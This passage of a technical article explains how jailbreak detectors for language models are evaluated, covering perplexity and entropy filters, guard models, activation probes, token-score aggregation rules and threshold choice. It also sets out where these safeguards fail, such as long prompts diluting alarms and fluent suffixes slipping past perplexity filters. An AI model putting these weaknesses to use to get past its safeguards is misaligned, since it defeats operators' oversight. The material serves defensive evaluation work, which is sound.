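# Prompt-level and token-level evaluation of jailbreak detectors, and how to choose an operating point for deployment

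## What a jailbreak detector does and how its alarms are counted

A jailbreak detector is a program that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attempt to get past the model's safety training. Companies that run chatbots and software agents add detectors because a model that refuses a harmful request in plain words will sometimes answer the same request in another form. Detectors miss some attacks and stop some people who wanted nothing harmful. Anyone choosing a detector needs to know how often it makes each mistake, but the published rates are based on counting rules that differ considerably between papers.

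### Jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, distinguishes jailbreaks, which aim at output that breaks the safety rules, from adversarial attacks and prompt injection. An adversarial attack, in the general sense, is any deliberate change to an input that makes a model err. In prompt injection, someone plants text in the material a model is working on to hijack its task.

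When a detector guards a model, an attacker has to get past both. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such defences, therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the detector lets it through and the model then produces something harmful. Catching an attack prompt does not always prevent a harm, because the model would have refused some of those prompts without the detector. For this reason, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, treat their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught and make no claim about how many harmful answers were prevented.

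People write many jailbreaks by hand, and software generates others. An adversarial suffix is text that an optimisation program appends to a request and adjusts until the model is likely to comply. Early suffixes looked like gibberish. Newer programs also optimise for readability, which makes their output much harder to tell from ordinary text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, assembled 1,012 suffix attacks from five programs, 612 of them from programs designed to keep the text fluent. A suffix also has a definite starting point, called its onset, so one can check where in the prompt an alarm went off as well as whether it did.

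### Where detectors sit

A detector can check the prompt before the model receives it, the reply before the user sees it, or both, and the results depend on which it checks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same filters in both positions. One filter was Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 65% of the prompts that the attack program AutoDAN produced against the model Llama-2-7B, and 28% of the replies. With a different attack, CodeChameleon, on the model Mistral-7B, it flagged 43% of the prompts and 74% of the replies. Part of the gap comes from the models rather than the filter. Llama-2-7B gave a harmful answer to only 17% of the AutoDAN prompts, so most of its replies contained nothing to flag, but the 28% is still calculated over all of them.

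Checking replies poses a separate problem because a chatbot usually streams its answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still producing it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a detector for this setting, describes three options. The first is to check the reply at the end, but the user may already have read the harmful part. The second is to hold back the whole reply until the check has finished, which loses the speed of streaming. The third is to score the reply as it appears and cut it off if necessary. *FreoStream* (2026) formalizes this third option: the detector judges each new piece of the reply using the user's query and everything generated so far, and generation stops at the first piece it judges unsafe.

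A streaming detector has to judge a reply before it is complete. According to *FreoStream*, this makes detectors needlessly block sensitive but harmless material and protect less well against jailbreaks. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes waiting for each sentence to finish, arguing that decisions based on fragments are unstable. Streaming also allows two errors that cannot occur when checking a finished text. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, the detector may stop a reply at its opening when the rest would have been harmless, or it may raise a correct alarm after the user has already seen the unsafe text.

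Some replies look harmless unless they are read with the prompt. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one detector for the prompt and a separate streaming detector for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with its prompt.

### Tokens, perplexity and entropy

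Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model predicts the next token by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Many detectors use these probabilities directly.

Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted the text that actually came. To compute it, take the natural logarithm of the probability of each token, reverse the sign, average over the text, and raise *e* to the result:

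PP = exp( −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token *t* | the tokens before it) ), for a text of T tokens.

Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, their mean is 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the third token had had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would have been 20. One very improbable token raises the perplexity of a short text much more than that of a long one.

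Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is before the next token arrives:

H = −Σ p · ln p, summed over all the candidate tokens.

If a model gives four candidate tokens a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one candidate 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy depends only on how the model spreads its probability, but perplexity also depends on which tokens appear. If one of the unlikely candidates appeared in the second case, it would contribute 4.6 to the average used to compute perplexity, and the entropy at that position would still be 0.17.

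### The main kinds of detector

A perplexity filter flags text to which the model assigns low probability. It adds almost no computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that early filters of this type work only against unreadable suffixes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built their benchmark around that weakness by picking harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the fluent attacks. Their own detector, CPD Online, raises an alarm when the entropy of the user's text has run above its usual level for long enough.

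A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Unlike a perplexity filter, it can classify text by its meaning, but it requires a separate model run. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that two versions of Llama Guard each took about half a second per prompt on a data-centre GPU.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to a technique for finding out what information a model's internal states contain. Probes need very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a simple probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

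Perplexity filters, entropy detectors and most probes first compute a number for each token. Guard models usually give one verdict per text, but the same family can include both designs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a "Gen" version that writes a single judgement on a complete text and a "Stream" version with an added output layer that classifies each token. Detectors that use the model's internal state can also give one score for a whole prompt. MTK, the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues study most closely, does this by comparing the model's state on a new prompt with its states on stored harmless and malicious prompts.

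Developers of token-scoring detectors still tend to report results per text, so they need an aggregation rule to turn each text's token scores into one score or decision. For example, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a text as unsafe in its comparisons if the detector triggers at any point.

### One table for all the basic measures

Most detectors give text a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious text, and raise an alarm when the score is at or above a threshold. Comparing these decisions with the true labels gives four counts, and nearly every measure in this field is a ratio of some of them.

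The benchmark of Alshaalan and Rodrigues makes a convenient example. It has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. With the model LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online reaches an F1 (a combined measure, defined just after the table) of 0.82, and 79.55% of the prompts that set it off are attacks. Working back from those two figures gives a detector that catches about 85% of the attacks and flags about 22% of the benign prompts. In whole prompts:

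| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 860 (true positives, TP) | 152 (false negatives, FN) | 1,012 |
| Benign prompts | 223 (false positives, FP) | 789 (true negatives, TN) | 1,012 |
| Total | 1,083 | 941 | 2,024 |

- **True-positive rate** (TPR, also called recall): the share of attacks that the detector flags. TP / (TP + FN) = 860 / 1,012 = 0.85.
- **False-positive rate** (FPR): the share of benign prompts that it flags. FP / (FP + TN) = 223 / 1,012 = 0.22.
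- **Precision**: the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. TP / (TP + FP) = 860 / 1,083 = 0.79.
- **F1**: the harmonic mean of precision and recall. 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,720 / 2,095 = 0.82.
- **Prevalence**: the share of attacks in the data. 1,012 / 2,024 = 0.50.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. The F1 formula leaves out the 789 benign prompts that passed unflagged.

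TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table, so changing the mix of attacks and benign prompts doesn't affect them, whereas precision and F1 use both rows and change with prevalence. A prevalence of 50% is very high. For a second test, meant to resemble live traffic, Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 724 (4.2%) were attacks.

All the counts in the table are for one threshold. Raising it moves prompts from the "flagged" column to the "not flagged" column in both rows, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces on stated data. The operating point in the example, with a TPR of 0.85 and an FPR of 0.22, would be a poor one for most services because more than one in five harmless prompts would set off an alarm.

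AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 3 and three benign prompts score 7, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. In the benchmark with matched perplexities, CPD Online has an AUROC of 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B, while the perplexity of the whole prompt has an AUROC of 0.46, no better than random scores.

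AUROC measures how well a detector ranks prompts, but a deployed detector must also decide which ones to allow or block. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes whether adversarial prompts tend to score above benign ones from whether the detector makes acceptable decisions under a limit on false positives.

### The choices behind a published figure

A detection rate depends on what is counted, where the threshold is set, and which data is used to set it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to spot misuse of an AI agent for hacking. They divided recorded sessions into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation, and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of the benign sessions in a validation set. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while a monitor built on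 a separate language model caught 72.7% at the same limit. These detection rates are measured over chunks, but the 5% limit applies to whole sessions. Because one false alarm is enough to flag a session, 5% of sessions is usually a stricter limit than 5% of chunks.

Evaluations also differ in what they count as a catch. Cunningham and colleagues treat an attack as stopped if the detector flags the exchange at any point while the model is replying, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that nearly every harmful reply in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a detector can score well on a per-reply count by classifying the prompt alone.

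Qwen3Guard's results show the effect of the threshold. Its "Gen" version sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so the modes act as two thresholds on a three-step scale. On ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real users, the largest model has an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 compared to 76.0 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 for English prompts by taking the better mode on each of seven benchmarks. Someone who runs the model has to pick one mode, because their traffic carries no benchmark label. The same seven results average 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing guard model in the same comparison.

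The data behind the threshold can matter just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold so that it would flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same threshold to benign ToxicChat prompts. The FPR came out between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models the detector was reading. A shift can also go the other way. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and on Anthropic's production traffic it refused 0.038%. (Those are shares of all traffic, attacks included, so they are not strictly false-positive rates.)

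AUROC can be reported without choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector needs one. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of suffix attacks on Llama-2, but caught only 11.4% of those attacks when its threshold was set for a 5% FPR on real users' prompts.

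## Turning token scores into one decision per prompt

A token-scoring detector may produce a few dozen scores for a short question and several hundred thousand for a prompt containing a code repository. The aggregation rule that reduces them to one score can greatly affect how well the detector performs. On Alshaalan and Rodrigues's benchmark, the negative log probability of each token under LLaMA-2-7B gives an AUROC of 0.46 with the mean, 0.78 with the maximum and 0.92 with a cumulative sum.

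In the formulas below, sₜ is the score of token t, T is the number of tokens in the text, and S is the score of the whole text.

### The mean over the whole text

The simplest rule averages the token scores:

S = (1/T) · Σ sₜ

Global perplexity, the perplexity of the whole prompt, ranks prompts in the same order as the mean token score. The mean detects texts that are unusual throughout, but it misses a short unusual passage in a long text because the ordinary tokens dilute it. Suppose ordinary tokens score 3 on average and the 20 tokens of an adversarial suffix score 8. If the suffix follows a 20-token request, the mean rises to 5.5, a perplexity of 245. If it follows a 980-token request, the mean is only 3.1, a perplexity of 22, compared with 20 for ordinary text.

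Google DeepMind measured this dilution in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.69% of short attacks. It missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of source code, for which the matching benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging token scores also makes the false-alarm rate depend on length. An average over few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short texts too often cross a threshold designed for long ones. If the scores are independent, the average's standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines this problem in detectors of AI-written text. With one detector, Binoculars, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written texts flagged 29.4% of those that were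 ten tokens long.

The average score can also shift with text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* reports that, for a plain log-likelihood score, a threshold set on long texts was too strict for short ones, so the detector missed more machine-written text. Such detectors flag predictable text, whereas a perplexity filter for jailbreaks flags unpredictable text, so the same shift would add false alarms on short prompts.

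### The maximum over tokens

The maximum rule keeps only the highest token score:

S = max sₜ

The maximum rule flags a text as soon as one token's score reaches the threshold. A streaming detector that stops a reply at the first such token therefore uses this rule, even if its developers don't describe it that way. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) explicitly uses the highest token score as the reply's score when it calculates AUROC.

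When a prompt's score is the maximum of its token scores, adding ordinary tokens cannot dilute it. This rule misses attacks whose tokens are all slightly unusual but never extreme. It also means that any single harmless token can trigger a false alarm if it scores high enough.

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt can miss a harmful request that it would have detected earlier in the prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested such probes on three language models. They caught about 95% of harmful requests in plain form, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks. In all 279, the probe detected the request where it appeared, but the score had dropped again by the last token.

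Taking the maximum score over all positions flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but it also flagged 100% of the benign prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Llama-3.1-8B, the XSTest prompts had an average maximum of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.229 at the last token. This is probably partly because the probes were trained only on last tokens, so nothing in their training pushed the scores down at other positions.

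Doda got much better results by modelling the order of the language model's internal states. The method fits one statistical model to harmful prompts and another to benign prompts, then scores a new prompt by how much better, per token, the first model fits it than the second. It caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and does not propose deploying it.

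### Why long texts set off more false alarms

Suppose each token of a benign text crosses the threshold by chance with probability q, independently of the others. The text avoids a false alarm only if all T tokens stay below the threshold, so

FPR = 1 − (1 − q)^T

With q = 0.0001, the rate depends on length as follows:

| Tokens in the text | Prompt-level FPR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
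| 10,000 | 63% |

A detector that wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 blocks most harmless texts of 10,000 tokens. To hold the FPR at 1% for that length, the per-token false positive rate q would have to be about one in a million.

Token scores in real text are not independent. A harmless passage about chemistry may produce several high scores in a row, but the text counts as only one false positive however many of its tokens cross the threshold. If crossings come in clusters of five on average, a text has only a fifth as many chances to trigger a false alarm. The FPR is then about 2% for 1,000 tokens and 18% for 10,000.

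Texts also differ in how often their tokens cross the threshold. Suppose that 10% of texts are on a sensitive subject and their tokens cross with probability 0.001, while the tokens of all other texts never cross. The average over all tokens is still 0.0001. The FPR is now 6.3% for texts of 1,000 tokens and 10% for texts of 10,000. It cannot exceed 10%, because the other 90% of texts never set off an alarm. But people who write about the sensitive subject get an alarm on nearly every long text.

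Correlation of this kind makes the FPR grow more slowly than the simple formula predicts. The FPR cannot exceed q times T under any form of dependence. That limit is 10% for 1,000 tokens, so the formula is close to the worst case for texts of that length. How much slower the growth is depends on the detector and the traffic, so an evaluator has to measure the FPR separately for short and long texts.

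*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided safe replies into five equal groups by length and examined where the false positives fell for two streaming detectors, its own and an earlier one called Kelp. On S-Eval, one of the two test sets, most of the false positives of both detectors fell in the longest group. If more than half of false positives fall in one fifth of the replies, an overall FPR of 5% means an FPR above 12.5% in that fifth.

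In their results, Kelp had a higher FPR when any token could trigger an alarm than when it judged only the finished reply, in all six combinations of model and test set. On safe replies from Qwen3-8B to prompts from WildGuard, the other test set, the FPR was 7.5% with alarms allowed at any token and 2.6% on finished replies. *SentGuard*, which checks a reply after each sentence, also counts a safe reply as a false positive if the detector flags any partial version of it.

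TRACE itself accumulates risk with a formula that closely resembles the one above:

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

Here a small neural network estimates each q, the risk that the current token adds. R can never fall, so if the network gave every token a q of 0.0001, R would pass 0.5 after about 6,900 tokens of harmless text. Garg and colleagues train the network on the value of R at the end of each reply, which penalises small risks that add up over a safe reply. This appears to help, since in five of the six combinations TRACE's FPR was slightly lower with the cumulative score than with its separate judgement of the finished reply.

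### The maximum over fixed windows

Windowed perplexity is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It averages the token scores inside short windows and keeps the highest average:

S = max over all windows of (1/w) · Σ sₜ, summed over the w tokens in the window

With a window of one token (w = 1), this is the maximum token score, and with a window as long as the text, it is the mean. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens, placed end to end.

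Averaging token scores over a window makes a detector less sensitive to single high scores and more sensitive to runs of moderately high ones. Suppose the scores of benign tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.72 then gives a false-alarm probability of 0.0001 per token. The average of ten tokens has a standard deviation of 0.32, so a threshold of 1.18 gives the same probability per window. Ten consecutive tokens that each score 1.5 trigger an alarm, although each is far below 3.72. A single token that scores 5 does not trigger one if the other nine score 0, because the window's average is 0.5.

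The rule can also miss a burst that is split between two windows. If five of the ten suspicious tokens fall in each window, both windows average 0.75 and neither is flagged. Overlapping windows avoid this, but there are more of them, so the detector has more chances to raise a false alarm.

The best window length varies across studies and models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, used perplexity to look for instructions that attackers had planted in emails. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of the attacks with no false alarms on benign emails and 90.5% at an FPR of 1%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that 20-token windows had the lowest F1 of the five lengths on all six models, which they attribute to long windows mixing the suffix with the harmless text around it. Their best length was 1 token for two models,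 10 for three and 15 for one.

Windows still rely on the attack containing improbable text. Shi and colleagues caught attacks made of unreadable tokens very well, but the filter did poorly against readable ones. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity and cause false alarms.

### Moving averages

An exponential moving average gives the most recent tokens the most weight and lets the influence of older ones fade gradually:

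Eₜ = α · sₜ + (1 − α) · Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

S = max Eₜ

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast old tokens lose influence. A token's influence halves at every step with α = 0.5, and about every seven steps with α = 0.1. If the scores are independent, α = 0.5 evens out random fluctuations about as well as an average of 3 tokens, and α = 0.1 about as well as an average of 19. This method has no window boundaries that could split a burst, and the detector only has to store one number between tokens.

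A large α lets single spikes through, while a small α reacts slowly and may miss a short burst. With α = 0.1, for example, ten tokens at a raised level bring the average only 65% of the way to that level.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several of these rules on the long prompts described above. The researchers set all the thresholds on short prompts, so the results show how the rules perform on longer prompts when the thresholds stay the same.

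| Rule | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Weighted mean with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Maximum over tokens (three versions) | 0.3% to 1.88% | 7.76% to 82.14% | 0.0% to 0.4% |
| Maximum over 10-token windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

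The two kinds of mean hardly ever flag a long prompt, harmless or harmful. The token maximum catches nearly every long attack but flags many harmless prompts, over 80% of them in one version. A moving average with α = 0.5 smooths over the equivalent of three tokens, which is probably too few when there are hundreds of thousands of positions. The windowed maximum is the only rule in the table with both error rates below 5%.

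The probes in the table also differ in design and training, so the rule does not explain all of the differences in their results. A comparison that comes closer to isolating the rule's effect applied two rules to the same probe, a larger version of the windowed one. With the maximum over windows, the probe flagged 1.0% of the long benign prompts and missed 5.19% of the long attacks. With the maximum over tokens, it flagged 6.53% of the benign prompts and missed none of the attacks.

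Training can also make up for a poor rule. After training on long prompts, the weighted mean missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long benign prompts, but this training was 22 times as expensive.

### Cumulative sums and the CPD Online detector

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over a normal level until they amount to something. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the test in 1954 to detect lasting changes in a series of measurements. CPD Online, the detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues, applies it to the entropy of the model's predictions, on the assumption that an optimised suffix keeps the model more uncertain than ordinary text does. It works as follows:

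1. Run the model over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message, and record the entropy at each token.
2. Take the median of these entropies as the normal level, μ. To get the spread, σ, find the median distance of the entropies from μ (the median absolute deviation, or MAD) and multiply it by 1.4826, which puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation.
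3. For each token of the user's message, compute Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ, where Hₜ is the entropy.
4. Update the running sum: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from W₀ = 0. The constant k, called the slack, is an amount that the detector subtracts at every token.
5. Raise an alarm at the first token where Wₜ ≥ h. Estimate the onset of the suffix as the token after the last one at which W was zero.

The median and the MAD keep a few odd tokens in the system prompt from distorting the baseline. If the system prompt had five tokens with entropies of 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 4.0, the median would be 1.2, the MAD 0.3 and σ 0.44. The ordinary standard deviation would be 1.22, mostly because of the last token. A user token with an entropy of 1.65 would get a Z of about 1.0 from the robust baseline.

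For a message of six tokens with k = 0 and h = 4, the sum develops like this:

| Token | Z | Calculation | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so reset | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 + 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.5 + 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.3 + 1.2 | 4.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at token 6. The sum last reset at token 2, so the estimated onset is token 3. None of the six values is unusual on its own, since the highest is 1.5 standard units above normal. With k = 0.5, the sum would have reached only 2.5 by token 6, too low to trigger the alarm.

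The rule detects a persistent rise in entropy, even a small one. It misses suffixes that are too short for the sum to reach the threshold h. At an average excess of 0.5 per token and k = 0, reaching h = 4 takes eight tokens. It also misses suffixes that leave the entropy unchanged or lower it, because negative values only push W towards zero. A harmless message will trigger the rule if it keeps the model more uncertain than the system prompt did.

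To rank prompts, the detector scores each one by the highest value that W reaches, so the score again depends on prompt length. If k = 0 and the benign values of Z average exactly zero, W behaves like a random walk with a floor, and its typical height grows with the square root of the length. A benign text of 10,000 tokens then reaches about ten times the height of one with 100 tokens. A positive slack counteracts this by lowering the sum at every step.

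### How CPD Online compares with windowed perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested both detectors with six models on their perplexity-matched benchmark. They chose each threshold to maximise F1 on part of the data and measured the result on the rest. For windowed perplexity, they report the window length that did best on each model, which favours the baseline.

| Model | Best window (tokens) | Windowed perplexity, F1 / AUROC | CPD Online, F1 / AUROC |
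|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 15 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

CPD Online has the higher F1 on all six models, but on Vicuna-7B the difference is only 0.001 and its AUROC is lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.85. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to Vicuna-7B's entropy varying less on benign prompts, so that a single improbable token is already informative. The leads of about 0.03 on Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B are also uncertain, because CPD Online's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.11 across the five parts of the data. CPD Online's lead also disappeared when the threshold came from types of attack other than the one in the test.

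The advantage is clearer when benign text is hard to predict. In a separate experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers first matched the perplexity of the benign prompts to that of the fluent attacks, then aimed for three times that level. The AUROC of 15-token windowed perplexity fell from 0.81 to 0.67, while CPD Online's rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

CPD Online differs from windowed perplexity in both its signal and its rule. To separate the two, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried each signal with each rule on LLaMA-2-7B:

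| Rule | Negative log-probability, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum (k = 0) | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
| Maximum over single tokens | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

Changing the rule from the maximum to the cumulative sum adds 0.14 to F1 for one signal and 0.12 for the other. Changing the signal shifts F1 by only 0.04 to 0.06, with negative log-probability, which perplexity filters use, scoring higher than entropy. Longer windows don't close the gap, since the best reaches an F1 of 0.737. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

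The effect of the slack k varies by model. Raising k from 0 to 0.5 lowers F1 from 0.77 to 0.71 on Vicuna-7B and from 0.80 to 0.70 on Vicuna-13B, both below windowed perplexity. Setting k to −0.5 gives the best F1 on every model, up to 0.86, but departs from the classical test. The sum then rises by half a unit at an average benign token, so the score partly measures prompt length. The benign prompts match the fluent attacks in perplexity, but not necessarily in length. If the attack prompts are longer because of their suffixes, some of the gain may come from length alone. A benchmark that also matched length would show whether it does.

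### Training a token probe from labels on whole exchanges

Unlike CPD Online, a probe needs training, and the available labels usually apply to whole texts. For Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had one label for each exchange between a user and a model, but they needed a probe that gives a sensible score after every token, even before it is clear how the exchange will end.

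The probe multiplies the model's activations at each token by learned weights and adds up the products. The result is a logit, zₜ, which converts to a probability of harm through 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ)). A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 3 means 95% and a logit of −4 means 2%.

During training, the researchers first smooth the logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)

This keeps one token with an accidentally high value from marking a whole exchange as harmful. They then compute the usual classification loss at each position, comparing the predicted probability with the label of the exchange, and take a weighted sum. The weights come from a softmax, which gives positions with high logits nearly all the weight:

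weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ / τ), with the sum over all positions and τ = 1

The weighting is used because harmful and harmless exchanges can begin in the same way. Two exchanges might share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Every position in the harmful exchange is labelled 1, and every position in the other is labelled 0. If every position counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% over the whole opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

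A harmful exchange might have three positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe scores the opening as harmless and the end as harmful, as a streaming detector should. With equal weights, the loss is 2.70, nearly all of it from the two correct judgements on the opening. With softmax weights, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss is 0.06. If the same logits came from a harmless exchange, the high value at the end would be a false alarm, and the loss would be 3.04 with softmax weights and 1.03 with equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues want this larger penalty because a single alarm during streaming blocks everything that follows.

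When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average to save storage. The researchers did not try training with the exponential moving average.

They tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to bypass the safeguards, with every threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the share of successful attacks, and combining them lowered it most. The finished probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching a classifier that is built on a separate language model and needs much more compute. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

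The softmax weighting may contribute to that. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that it works much like a maximum, so training concentrates on a few high-scoring positions. The probe then learns to react to technical terms, which also occur in harmless discussions among experts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses probes of this design and scores each text by the maximum of its smoothed token scores, so longer texts again have more chances to cross a threshold.

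He and colleagues train instead on the average of the eight highest 16-token windows, and add a penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. Together, these changes raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 35.55% relative to strong earlier streaming probes on attacks involving biology. However, the windows overlap and one extreme token lies in up to 16 of them, so averaging the best eight does not by itself prevent a single token from producing a high score. The effect of the averaging alone is also uncertain. On chemistry with Llama-3.1-8B, it raised a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates from 78.9 to 81.0 (out of 100), with a standard deviation of 2.8 between runs. He and colleagues report that performance still declines on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where scores stay high over many windows even though nobody asks for anything harmful.

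## Scoring alarms token by token

Two detectors can get the same prompt-level score by flagging the same prompts for different reasons. One may react to the adversarial suffix and the other to an unusual word in the question before it. A token-level evaluation also checks which tokens each detector flags. This requires labels for the adversarial or harmful tokens in each text, which are harder to get than labels for whole texts.

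Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced an early detector of this kind in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*. They treat tokens the language model predicted with high probability as normal and tokens with high perplexity as adversarial. Single tokens are weak evidence, since ordinary text contains surprising words and an adversarial suffix contains some predictable ones. The method therefore also considers neighbouring tokens and favours unbroken adversarial stretches.

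A simplified version of such a rule shows how neighbouring tokens affect a label. Each token has a value, positive if it is more surprising than some cutoff and negative if it is less. The rule chooses the labelling with the highest score, which is the sum of the values of the tokens labelled adversarial, minus 1 for each change of label between neighbours. If four tokens in a row have the values 2, 3, −1 and 2, the third is normal when judged alone. But labelling it normal raises the sum by 1 and adds two changes of label, which subtract 2, so the rule labels all four tokens adversarial.

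In later work, CPD Online estimates where a suffix begins in a prompt, while streaming detectors score a model's reply as it appears. To train and test the streaming detectors, researchers first had to work out where replies turn harmful.

### The measures

The basic token-level measures count true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives over tokens instead of prompts. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, of which tokens 81 to 100 are an adversarial suffix, and a detector flags token 60 and tokens 86 to 95.

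| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | Share of flagged tokens that lie in the labelled span | 10 / 11 = 0.91 |
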